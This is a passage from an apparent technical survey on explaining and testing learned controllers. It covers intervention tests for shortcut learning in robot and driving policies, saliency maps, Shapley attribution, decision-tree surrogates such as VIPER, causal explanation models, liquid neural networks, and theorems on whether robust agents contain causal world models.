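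More recent models have not solved these tests. *APT* (2026) reports 63.1% with a changed starting pose, higher than any of the ten earlier models, but its 77.6% with reworded instructions is below OpenVLA-OFT's figure. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports a fall from 98.0% to 75.0% on one of the four groups of tasks, averaged over all the alterations. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces the fault to training data assembled from separate collections that differ greatly from one another but contain little variety within each. To counter the fault, *CofactVLA* (2026) compares the network's processing with and without the instruction during training, and reports a gain of 52.3 percentage points on a real robot in unfamiliar conditions.

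Such tests are reliable only if the intervention changes what it is meant to change and nothing else. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models with scores above 90% nearly collapse when object positions or tasks change. But *RageVLA* (2026) points out that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. In the usual set-up, the robot therefore receives the old instruction but is scored on the new task. This affects the results for changed tasks but not for changed positions. *SimpleMemVLA* notes a smaller flaw in LIBERO-Plus, where every kind of change except rewording also adds a tag to the instruction.

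*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses a stricter design. It records everything a robot model receives during one successful run, then feeds the recording back with only the instruction changed. The random noise used to generate the actions also stays the same. The robot does not carry out the new actions, so they cannot change the situations being compared.

In driving, the car's own speed can act like the lamp, because it reflects how the driver was already driving. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites findings that a network can get competitive scores from the car's motion and route alone, without seeing the road. These scores usually come from comparing planned paths with recorded human ones. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the reliance on the car's motion to network designs that mix motion data with camera data, and its remedy includes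 a branch that plans without the motion data. Such networks perform worse when they actually drive, which *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes to causal confusion. Its improved network succeeded in 48.64% of the test drives in Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark.

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests driving networks that are already trained. It removes one detected object at a time from the network's internal list and measures how far the planned path moves. Removing the car in front should change the plan, so a large effect is not itself a fault. The method therefore also uses positions and speeds to calculate whether each object could physically matter. An object counts as a spurious influence if it moves the planned path but could not physically matter.

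On constructed scenes where the right answers were known, this method had an F1 score of 0.92, against 0.50 for the next-best method. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In real traffic data, relevant road users moved the plan of SparseDrive, a published driving network, 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average, but in some frames an irrelevant one moved it just as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant ones changed the standard scores by less than 0.1 metres, so the problem would not have shown up in those scores.

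*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) checked whether the driving network DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user when it collided in simulated near-crash scenes. It had in 95.9% of the collisions. This rules out missed detection as the main explanation, but finding out what the network responded to instead would take further interventions.

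### Heat maps and attribution scores

Every test so far began with a suspect, such as the lamp, the floor or the instruction. A heat map, also called a saliency map, searches the whole image for parts that affect the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one by blurring a small patch at a time:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M
S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

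I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at pixel (i, j) and fades with distance. ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. π(I) is the list of scores the network gives the possible actions, before the network converts them to probabilities. S is large where blurring changes these scores a lot, and the map shows S as a colour over the image.

To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with added dots that gave away an expert's next move, and control agents on frames with random dots. The two kinds played alike, but their heat maps clearly differed, showing that the first kind relied on the dots. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. The share who correctly judged the control agent more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the heat maps.

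In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply masking to robot models. They report that the share of influence from irrelevant parts of the image predicts how well a model will perform in new conditions.

Shapley values give each input a share of the credit for an output. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For n inputs, the share of input i is

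φᵢ = Σ_T [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T)] / (n · C(n−1, |T|))

The sum runs over every set T of the other inputs, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of such sets of the same size. g(T) is the expected output when only the inputs in T have their actual values. The formula thus adds input i to each possible set and averages the changes. With two inputs it reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [g({1}) − g(∅)] + ½ [g({1, 2}) − g({2})]

The difficulty is how to treat the inputs outside T. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a two-input example to show that this choice can determine whether an unused input gets credit. To apply the example to braking, suppose a network brakes when the sensor is on and ignores the lamp. For simplicity, the lamp has no lag and both are on in half of all frames. In the frame to be explained, both are on and the car brakes.

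| | Absent input inferred from the other | Absent input left to vary as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Expected braking, neither known | ½ | ½ |
| Expected braking, sensor on | 1 | 1 |
| Expected braking, lamp on | 1 | ½ |
| Expected braking, both on | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor's share | ¼ | ½ |
| Lamp's share | ¼ | 0 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. If the analyst infers the sensor's state from the lamp, a lit lamp means an obstacle, so the car must be braking. If the analyst lights the lamp by intervention, the sensor is still on only half the time. Inference gives half of the credit to the lamp, an input that the network never uses.

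Janzing and colleagues conclude that intervention is the right choice, because the question is what the network does with its inputs, not how obstacles and lamps occur together in the world. SHAP, a widely used software package, was based in theory on inference but approximated it by treating the inputs as independent. This accidentally produced the interventional version, and Janzing and colleagues warn against trying to "improve" the approximation. Anyone reading SHAP scores needs to know which version produced them.

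In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft, van Zijl (2022) applied SHAP to a flight controller that keeps learning in flight. For short stretches of a simulated mission, he fitted a straight line between each input and its SHAP value. The slope shows how strongly the controller reacts to that input, for example how much it moves the elevator as the angle of attack changes. He then tracked the slopes through a flight in which the ailerons became 25% less effective after 67 seconds, to show how the controller adapted.

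The method suits flight controllers because they have a few named inputs, rather than the thousands of pixels in a camera image. But those inputs depend on one another. A slower aircraft needs a higher angle of attack to stay level, so varying only speed or only angle of attack can produce flight conditions that the controller will rarely encounter.

### Testing claims drawn from heat maps

A heat map shows that blurring a region changes the output, and people then add their own explanation of why. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used heat maps to explain learned agents. Of these, 40 proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

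Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations on two Atari games by changing the state of the game itself, so that the network received a normal picture of a different situation. In Breakout, the player breaks through a wall of bricks with a ball, and agents are known for making a tunnel to get the ball behind the wall. Heat maps are bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright region should move when the tunnel does. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted and mirrored the bricks, they found that whether the heat map was bright around the tunnel depended on where the tunnel was in the picture.

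In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the heat map as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, to different degrees, while the brightness of the score hardly changed. The agent did use the score, but the heat map gave almost no indication of how much a given change would reduce the reward. They also tested the impression that enemies become brighter on the map as they approach the player. They found no meaningful effect of distance, either in recorded play or when they moved the enemies.

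These results come from one type of agent in two games. The Breakout test measured whether the heat map followed the tunnel, but not whether the agent still aimed at it. The results still show that a plausible reading of a heat map can be wrong. They are also consistent with the experiment with the dots, where the heat map highlighted the right place and the researchers already knew what was there. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by intervention.

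### What goes wrong

Changing the input, for example by adding a blurred patch or a grey square, may produce an image that a camera would not record and the network was not trained on. Training does not determine how the network should respond to such an image. If the car brakes when somebody masks the lamp with a black square, it may be responding to the square rather than to the hidden lamp. Changing the scene in a simulator, as Atrey and colleagues did, avoids this problem if the simulator is realistic. An intervention can also change more than the analyst intended, as with the tags in LIBERO-Plus. If a controller has a memory, repeated interventions in one run may affect later responses, so it is safer to restart from the same saved state each time.

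Changing one input at a time can miss how inputs work together. For example, if a network brakes for either the obstacle or the lamp and a frame contains both, removing just one changes nothing, so a heat map would show no influence for either. Shapley values avoid this mistake. Measured against an empty road with the lamp off, they give each input a share of ½. But they give the same shares to a network that brakes only when both are present. These scores therefore can't be used to tell the two networks apart, even though covering the lamp would release the brake only in the second.

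Fei and colleagues look for such interactions by making two of their changes to a robot's task at once. Under their definition, two changes do not interact if the success rate with both, multiplied by the rate with neither, equals the product of the rates with each alone. For example, if a robot succeeds in 90% of normal tasks and in 60% under either change alone, it should succeed in 40% under both. A lower figure means the combination causes difficulties of its own. Seven kinds of change make 21 pairs but 128 possible combinations, even if each change comes in only one strength.

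Nobody can try every input. The greyscale frames in the Atari experiments of Greydanus and colleagues had 6,400 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ possible frames. Analysts therefore divide the inputs into groups and sample from each. Déletang and colleagues tested an agent this way after training it only with rewards in the southern part of a room. It collected the reward with probability 0.986 when the reward was in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. Averaging over the whole room or dividing it into the wrong groups would have hidden this pattern.

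Choosing the groups requires some idea of what might matter. Déletang and colleagues say the main challenge of their method is finding the right hypotheses and experiments, which they do not know how to automate. In their maze, it was easy to suspect the floor. In a camera image from a real road, the equivalent of the lamp may be a shadow or a reflection that nobody thinks to vary. More testing under the same conditions will not reveal that the controller relies on it if it still accompanies the right action.

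## Describing or replacing a controller with a simpler model

An analyst who does not know what to vary can fit a simpler, readable model, called a surrogate, to the controller's behaviour and examine it for possible causes of that behaviour. Many surrogates are decision trees, which choose an action by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Some researchers use these trees to describe a network that stays in service, while others want to replace the network with the tree. A tree that works well as a replacement can still describe the network poorly.

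### Fidelity and performance

Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, explains why, extending an argument that Zhi-Hua Zhou made in 2004 about models that classify data. Fidelity measures how well the readable model agrees with the black box, and accuracy measures how well it agrees with the right answers:

fidelity = 1 − E[ℓ(f_W(x), f_B(x))]
accuracy = 1 − E[ℓ(f_W(x), h(x))]

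Here f_W is the readable model, f_B is the black box, and h is the correct answer. ℓ is a penalty between 0 and 1 for disagreeing, and E is the average over inputs x. Wherever the black box is wrong, the readable model can't both match it and be correct, so fidelity and accuracy conflict. Zhou and Bewley argue that no compromise between the two makes sense. Someone who will keep using the network needs a readable model that copies its mistakes in order to reveal them, while someone who will discard the network wants a model without those mistakes.

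Accuracy and fidelity are both harder to define for controllers. Driving has no set of correct actions to score against, so total reward has to replace accuracy, and two policies can earn the same reward while acting quite differently. Fidelity depends on the situations in which the analyst compares the controller with the simpler model, and those situations depend partly on which of the two is driving.

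Suppose an analyst uses the rule "brake if there is an obstacle" to describe the network that brakes for either the obstacle or the lamp. In the recording of 1,000 frames, the two disagree only in the ten frames where an obstacle has just gone and the lamp is still lit, so fidelity is 99%. If the rule drives, it drives exactly as the human did, and fidelity is again 99%. If the network drives and the first obstacle is in view from frame 51 to frame 60, the network never releases the brake afterwards, whereas the rule would release it in frame 61. They therefore agree in only 60 of the 1,000 frames, or 6%. The rule drives better than the network but doesn't explain why the car is stuck.

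Bewley cites an earlier experiment in which he and his co-authors fitted trees to several car-driving policies. The largest trees agreed with the policies on more than 99.9% of unseen decisions, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

### Causal models of what actions do

A decision tree lists the conditions under which a controller takes an action, but people who ask why it acted often want to know what the action was meant to achieve. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) answer that question with a causal model of the action's effects.

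Their action influence model is a structural causal model with an action attached to each arrow. A variable has a separate equation for each action that can change it, and the reward variables are the ones from which no further arrow leads. The main example is a reduced version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies, with four actions and nine state variables. Two of the equations have this form:

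supply depots = F_build-depot(workers)
army units = F_train-marine(supply depots, barracks)

The second equation applies only when the agent trains a marine.

A person has to draw the graph. The program then fits the equations, which are regressions, while the agent is training. It stores every step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, then samples stored steps at random and uses each one to update only the equations for the action taken. Linear regressions were adequate in most of the six test tasks.

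To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. Depots allow more army units, and army units destroy enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the answer includes only its first and last links. For "Why not build barracks?", the program also follows the chain from building barracks. It uses the equations to calculate the values that would have favoured barracks, then reports where the two chains differ. In the published example, the agent had one depot, and having three would have favoured barracks. The answer was that building a depot was more desirable because it gave the agent more depots, which served the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

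Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people in four groups of 30. Everyone watched clips of the agent playing. One group received no explanations, and another received statements that an action would probably increase some relevant variable. The other two groups received causal explanations, either in the standard form or in a more detailed one. All participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored two points for a correct prediction, one for answering "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction.

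| Explanations received | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, standard | 10.90 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The standard causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than relevant variables (p = 0.034), but the detailed version did not. None of the explanations significantly affected trust.

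The explanations helped people predict the agent's actions, but this does not make them faithful. The model describes only how actions affect the game, so with the same graph and equations, an agent that pressed buttons at random would get the same explanations for its actions. People may have predicted better simply because the agent played sensibly, so they could often guess its next move from knowing what helps to win. For the car in frame 90, such a model would give the explanation that braking lowers speed and so prevents collisions, which is true of braking in general but is not why the network braked.

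*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same group, acknowledges that the equations model the environment and not the policy, so they can show that an action was sensible without showing why the agent chose it. The new version therefore adds a small decision tree fitted to the agent's recorded choices. It also adds a network that predicts which later action the current one makes possible, because people often mentioned such an action when they explained the agent in their own words. The tree predicted the agent's next action better than the equations had in all six tasks, for example with 97% accuracy against 95% in StarCraft II and 68% against 57% for a two-legged walking robot.

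The tree contains information about how the agent chooses, but the method discards some of it. An explanation keeps a variable from the tree only if it lies on the causal chain from the action to the reward. In one example, the tree's reasons for building a supply depot are that there are four army units and one barracks, but the explanation omits the barracks. A filter like this would remove the lamp from an explanation of braking, because the lamp plays no part in how braking prevents collisions, and the engineer would then lack the one fact needed to find the fault.

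In a study with 90 people, the share of correct predictions rose from 38% without explanations to 60% with the new explanations in one scenario, and from 62% to 80% in another. The new explanations were significantly better than the older causal ones only in a third scenario, at 81% against 50%. In that scenario, participants chose their own next action to help the agent instead of predicting its behaviour, and knowledge of the environment is enough for that task.

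Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, removed the need for a hand-drawn graph, though a person still has to specify the variables. Their program draws an arrow from a current variable to a next-step variable if the two remain statistically dependent once all other current variables are known. It then trains a small network for each next-step variable, with weights that show how much each input matters under a given action. This also lets it handle continuous actions, such as throttle settings. In a task designed to contain misleading correlations, the method recovered the true dependencies with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% using the weights alone.

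A learned graph can show only the relationships that the agent's behaviour revealed. In a StarCraft II task, the graph had no arrow from the number of workers to money, although more workers bring in more money, because the agent had rarely tried building more of them. In a spacecraft-landing task, the graph had no arrow into the variable for whether the spacecraft had come to rest. Yu and colleagues accept that the policy gave too few opportunities to detect one, but they also conclude from the missing arrow that coming to rest was not an important consideration for the policy. This does not follow, because a policy can depend on a variable whose causes the data do not reveal.

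Yu and colleagues also used their model to help train agents, and they argue that this makes the model's explanations more faithful to the agent's intentions. But the policy is still a separate neural network, and the graph does not show which inputs that network relies on.

### Finding what makes a policy succeed or fail

A causal model can also summarise whole episodes instead of single actions. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look for patterns in behaviour that make episodes go well or badly. Their method has four steps:

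1. Let the policy act, and add a small random nudge to each action before it takes effect.
2. Record the states, the actions and the total reward Y.
3. Learn a function that condenses all the states and actions into one number, Z, and another that condenses all the nudges into a single change to Z.
4. Adjust both functions until a small causal model, with one arrow from Z to Y, responds to changes in Z as the full system responds to the nudges.

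The fourth step aims at a consistency condition:

τ[P_low(i)] = P_high(ω(i))

P_low(i) is the probability distribution of everything in the detailed record under a list of nudges i. The function τ converts each detailed outcome into its summary, Z and Y, and ω converts the nudges into a change to Z. The condition holds when nudging the real system and then summarising the outcome gives the same distribution as making the corresponding change to Z in the small model. Researchers who study the inside of networks use a similar condition to compare a high-level account of a network with its activations.

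The summary would be a poor explanation if very different ones satisfied the condition equally well. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact solution, if there is one, is unique apart from the scale and zero point of Z. They make three assumptions:

- Noise and nudges simply add to the other influences on each state and action, and the noise in states and actions is independent of the noise in rewards.
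- The noise in states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, which is true of the normal distribution.
- Z has some effect on Y.

The condition must also hold for nudges of every size to every state and action variable. The experiments on controllers do not meet this requirement, because they nudge only the actions and can try only a finite number of nudges. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that if the nudges leave part of the range uncovered, infinitely many summaries can reduce their main measure of error to zero. They add a penalty that pushes Z towards a normal distribution, in order to make good solutions more likely. They also make the result readable by building Z as a sum of smooth curves, one for each variable at each moment, which they can display as a heat map.

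Their first controllers swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. One policy did better when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung anticlockwise. Comparing average rewards for the two positions confirmed this difference. The task is symmetrical and the starting positions were random, so the bias came from training. For a second policy, the method indicated that more negative torque would help, especially late in the episode. This policy sometimes let the upright pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then drove it through a full turn to recover.

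In a simulated table-tennis task, a robot arm received less reward when it swung forward too early. It also did worse with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net, and the positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern. Nudging the arm cannot change an incoming ball's flight, so the findings about the ball come from natural differences between episodes, not from an intervention.

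Each experiment ran ten million episodes, 100 for each of 100,000 sets of nudges. Collecting the table-tennis data took about 3,400 hours of processor-core time, so the method is practical only with a simulator. The method explains the reward, which shows someone where to look for improvements to the pendulum policy. For the car with the lamp, it could show that braking less on an empty road earns more reward. An engineer would still have to vary the inputs to find out what caused the braking.

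### Extracting a decision tree

A tree that reproduces a network's choices comes closer to describing the policy itself. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, the best-known algorithm for extracting one. They wanted trees mainly because it is much easier to prove things about a tree than about a network. The algorithm works as follows:

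1. The trained network controls the system, and the program records each situation and the network's action in it.
2. The program draws a sample from the record, favouring situations where a wrong action would be costly, and fits a tree to it.
3. The tree takes control. The program asks the network what it would have done in each situation the tree reaches, and adds the answers to the record.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and keeps the best tree.

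The third step deals with the known weakness of behavioural cloning, because the tree receives corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to. The second step gives each situation s a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control. Q(s, a) is the total if the controller takes action a once and the network then resumes control. Suppose a child is in the road and the network brakes. Braking leads to a total of 50 and not braking to −950, so the weight is the difference, 1,000. On an empty road, where the worst action lowers the total by only 2, the weight is 2. The program is therefore 500 times as likely to pick a given frame with the child as a given frame of empty road, so the tree's limited number of questions go to cases where the choice of action matters.

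In the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967. A simplified Pong took 31 nodes, and balancing a pole on a cart took 3, which is a single test with two outcomes. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

These trees did not have to interpret images. The network that played Pong received the screen, but its tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, that another program had extracted. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes VIPER as limited to inputs with few dimensions and poor at continuous control. It proposes an alternative in which the network itself compares the current situation with typical examples of each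 action, learned during training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists attempts to extend VIPER's approach, including one that builds a tree that takes the objects in a game's image and their positions as input.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) extracted trees with a maximum size of 1,024 from ten trained networks. The table gives five of its results, before any pruning, and shows where trees score about as well as networks.

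| Task | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | 488 ± 59 | 500 ± 0 |
| Swimming robot (Swimmer) | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 233 ± 58 | 149 ± 34 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 5,023 ± 356 | 8,898 ± 124 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 3,917 ± 401 |

On the running and walking tasks, the trees received about half as much reward as the networks. On one landing task, the tree received more reward than the network it came from. This is an advantage if the tree is meant to replace the network, but if it is meant to describe the network, it fails to show what limited the network's performance.

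Whether people can read such trees depends on the trees' size and on what the reader wants to know. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with up to 15 successive tests have about 1,800 internal nodes per agent, and trees with up to 20 have about 4,200. Anyone can explain a single action of the smaller tree by listing at most 15 test results, but nobody can hold the whole policy in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that VIPER's trees always give the rules behind an action but can be too large for a person to work through.

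Simple tasks allow much smaller trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) extracts controllers with 3 to 31 decision nodes. Its method adds nodes step by step where they are useful, so the trees can grow lopsided. With enough nodes, these trees came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size.

Researchers can also get a readable policy without extracting it from a network. *SPOT* (2025) explains that they can train a tree directly or search for a policy among short programs in a purpose-built language. A policy obtained this way isn't derived from a network, so there is no fidelity to check.

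A tree can have faults that the original network does not. In the simplified Pong, an automatic check of the 31-node tree found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The network did not have this fault, though Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. They repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, and then proved that it never lost. Their proofs are about the tree, which they intended to use as the controller. Bewley takes these proofs to be about the network, and objects that the tree's training data came from situations that the tree reached and the network might not. His objection applies to anyone who offers such a proof as evidence about the network.

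A surrogate can also mislead about which input matters. If two inputs nearly always agree, the tree-fitting program may pick either, since a recording of the network's choices may do little to show which one the network uses. The network's own training had the same problem, because the recording of the human driver did little to favor the sensor over the lamp. If the tree uses the lamp, the network may use it too, and the analyst can test this by covering the lamp while the network drives.

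### Controllers with few neurons

Some researchers try to make the network itself small enough to follow. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, took their design from the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. A conventional image-processing network first reduces the camera image to 32 features. These feed a circuit of 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron, which sets the steering. The circuit has 19 neurons and 253 connections. The activation x of each neuron changes over time according to an equation of roughly this form:

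dx/dt = −(k + f)x + fA

Here k and A are constants, and f depends on the signals the neuron receives. A stronger signal pushes x closer to A and makes x respond faster. Networks of such neurons are often called liquid networks.

Lechner and colleagues trained the circuit by imitation to keep a car in its lane. It steered a real car, and it performed better than much larger networks when noise was added to the camera image. In heat maps, its attention appeared to concentrate on the road. Experiments by Atrey and colleagues on Atari games showed that such an impression must be tested by intervention before it counts as an explanation.

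Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, claimed that networks of this type can learn causal structure. They argued that the networks' equations have the form of a dynamic causal model, a tool from brain imaging that describes how brain regions affect one another and how outside inputs change those effects. In simulated drone flights, their networks completed navigation tasks on which other networks with memory failed. Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Flight Navigation Out of Distribution with Liquid Neural Networks*, tested such networks on real drones. The networks learned from human-controlled flights towards a target. When the scenery changed drastically, they still found the target, and did so more reliably than the other designs in the comparison.

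The equations of any network describe how its units affect one another, so they are a causal model of the network. The mathematical argument does not show that a liquid network is also a causal model of the road, which would need parts that represent obstacles, brakes and lamps and relate to one another as those things do. A liquid network that had learned to brake for the lamp would satisfy the same equations as one that had learned to brake for obstacles.

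The drone flights are better evidence, because changing the scenery is a kind of intervention. If a drone trained among green leaves still finds its target after the leaves are gone, it was not relying on them. But such a test rules out only the cues it changes. The dashboard lamp looks the same in summer and winter, so a car that brakes for the lamp would pass a test in the snow as easily as one that brakes for obstacles. Testing a controller under more varied changes rules out more of these shortcuts.

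Because the circuit has few units, an engineer can delete each of its 253 connections in turn and see how the steering changes, which would be infeasible with billions. But the circuit's inputs are 32 unlabelled features from an image-processing network with tens of thousands of weights. Learning that a neuron responds to the seventeenth feature explains little until someone finds out what that feature responds to. The neurons also affect one another in loops, so the effect of one depends on the recent activity of the rest.

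Even a tiny network can be hard to interpret. Two units are enough to implement the obstacle-or-lamp rule. An engineer can read them easily if one represents the obstacle and the other represents the lamp on an empty road, but not if they compute max(0, S + L) and max(0, S + L − 1).

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, developers should use models that people can understand from the start instead of explaining black boxes. Her main objection to surrogates is that they cannot be completely faithful, because a surrogate that always agreed with the original would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation in the other 10% of cases, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has reason to distrust both models.

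She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of convictions. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and prior offences and predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. She argues that such results are to be expected when a data set allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, because at least one of them is likely to be simple. Developers who assume they need a black box may never have looked for a simple one.

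Critics can object that camera images, unlike tables of data, have no meaningful columns. Rudin replies that networks can be built to compare parts of an image with typical examples, so that people can see which examples a decision was based on. But a neural network still computes the resemblance, and people may not know what that resemblance is based on. Controllers with a readable tree have a similar problem. The Pong tree is readable because its inputs are the ball's position and velocity, but the program that finds the ball on the screen may still be a black box. For example, a car with readable braking rules could stop for a plastic bag because its vision network misclassified the bag as a child.

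The evidence on how much performance a simpler model loses also differs by task. Recent trees match networks at balancing a pole, which supports Rudin, but trees with a maximum size of 1,024 lose about half the reward at running and walking. Another readable policy might do better, since these results cover only one extraction method and one size limit. Still, the developer of a walking robot cannot currently assume that a readable replacement will perform as well as the network. Using trees with thousands of nodes to reduce the loss sacrifices much of the readability that was the reason for using trees.

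Another reply is that not every explanation of a black box is a surrogate. Someone who covers the lamp and sees the brake release learns something about the network itself, without needing a simpler model that agrees with it everywhere. Rudin's figure of 10% applies to surrogates meant to cover the whole policy. Her argument is strongest where a readable model performs as well as the network, because then there is little reason to keep the network and its faults. Where no such model is available, an analyst can still use a surrogate to choose what to test, provided they measure its fidelity in situations the network itself reaches.

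## Whether a competent controller must contain a causal model

Tests from outside can give an analyst causal knowledge about a controller, but Rörbeck argues that the controller itself has none. He calls the knowledge in neural networks "purely covariational", meaning they learn only which things vary together. In his view, this is useful for prediction but not for achieving goals or explaining anything. Thórisson more cautiously suggests that an inability to represent causal relations may be a large part of why networks are hard to explain. He stresses that an agent needs to know the direction of causation to get things done.

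Neural networks can represent a causal relation. A structural equation such as L(t) = B(t−1) is arithmetic, and a single unit with a weight of 1 can compute it. The unit's output counts as causal knowledge if it stays correct when someone intervenes on the brake. It is harder to determine whether training produces anything like this.

The answer may depend on how the controller is trained. A network that imitates recordings never tries an action of its own, so Rörbeck's claim is most plausible for such a network. In reinforcement learning, the controller's own actions are interventions. Their results show what those actions do, but show less about things the controller cannot change, such as how the lamp is wired. Several researchers have tried to avoid the question of training by proving that any controller that performs well enough must contain a model.

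### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result of this kind comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is a controller that keeps some outcome steady. The theorem measures steadiness by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict.

The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this function as a model, but it can be trivial. For example, a car with its brake locked on regulates its speed perfectly at zero by taking the same action in every state, so nobody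 could learn anything about the road from its policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *General agents contain world models*. Both papers replace the theorem with a result about what an observer could work out from a good controller's choices.

### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that scores the result. Someone then intervenes on the environment by fixing, shifting or reversing a variable's value, or by choosing at random among such changes. The agent receives a description of the change but cannot retrain. Its regret is the best achievable average utility minus its own.

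If the regret is zero under all such interventions, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and probabilities of all variables that influence the utility, including those the agent never observes. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links and whose probabilities have an error that grows in proportion to the regret. The result holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones in which a variable's influence on average utility cancels out.

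The proof works by finding the point at which the best decision changes. Suppose a roadside sign can warn drivers or stay blank. It scores 1 for warning when the road is slippery or staying blank when the road is not, and 0 otherwise. The program controlling the sign gets no readings of the weather or the road, but it receives a description of what the experimenters are doing. The experimenters want to find p, the probability that the road is slippery if they make it rain.

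1. The experimenters make it rain. With probability q they do nothing else, and otherwise they also dry the road.
2. The road is now slippery with probability qp, so warning is the better choice if qp is more than ½.
3. They raise q from 0 towards 1 and find that the program switches from blank to warning at q = 0.625.
4. At the switch, 0.625p = ½, so p = 0.8.

A similar test with no rain, in which the experimenters sometimes wet the road, might give 0.1. The difference between 0.8 and 0.1 shows that rain makes the road slippery, and the experimenters learned this by watching only the sign. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition behind the general result. To control the utility despite disturbances, an agent must account for the causes of the utility, the causes of those causes, and so on.

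Two of the assumptions matter for controllers. The first is that the best policy must depend on how the environment behaves. This assumption fails for a car that can see obstacles directly and only has to decide whether to brake for them. Its best policy is to brake for obstacles and nothing else, however common obstacles are and however the lamp is wired, so it could have zero regret under every intervention on the lamp without containing a model of anything.

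The second assumption is that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. This holds for the sign in the example but not for most controllers, since a car that brakes changes what happens next. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result without this restriction. Their example is a factory robot that moves about, uses tools and transforms products. They also give an algorithm for extracting the causal knowledge that can use what the analyst already knows.

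### Reaching many different goals

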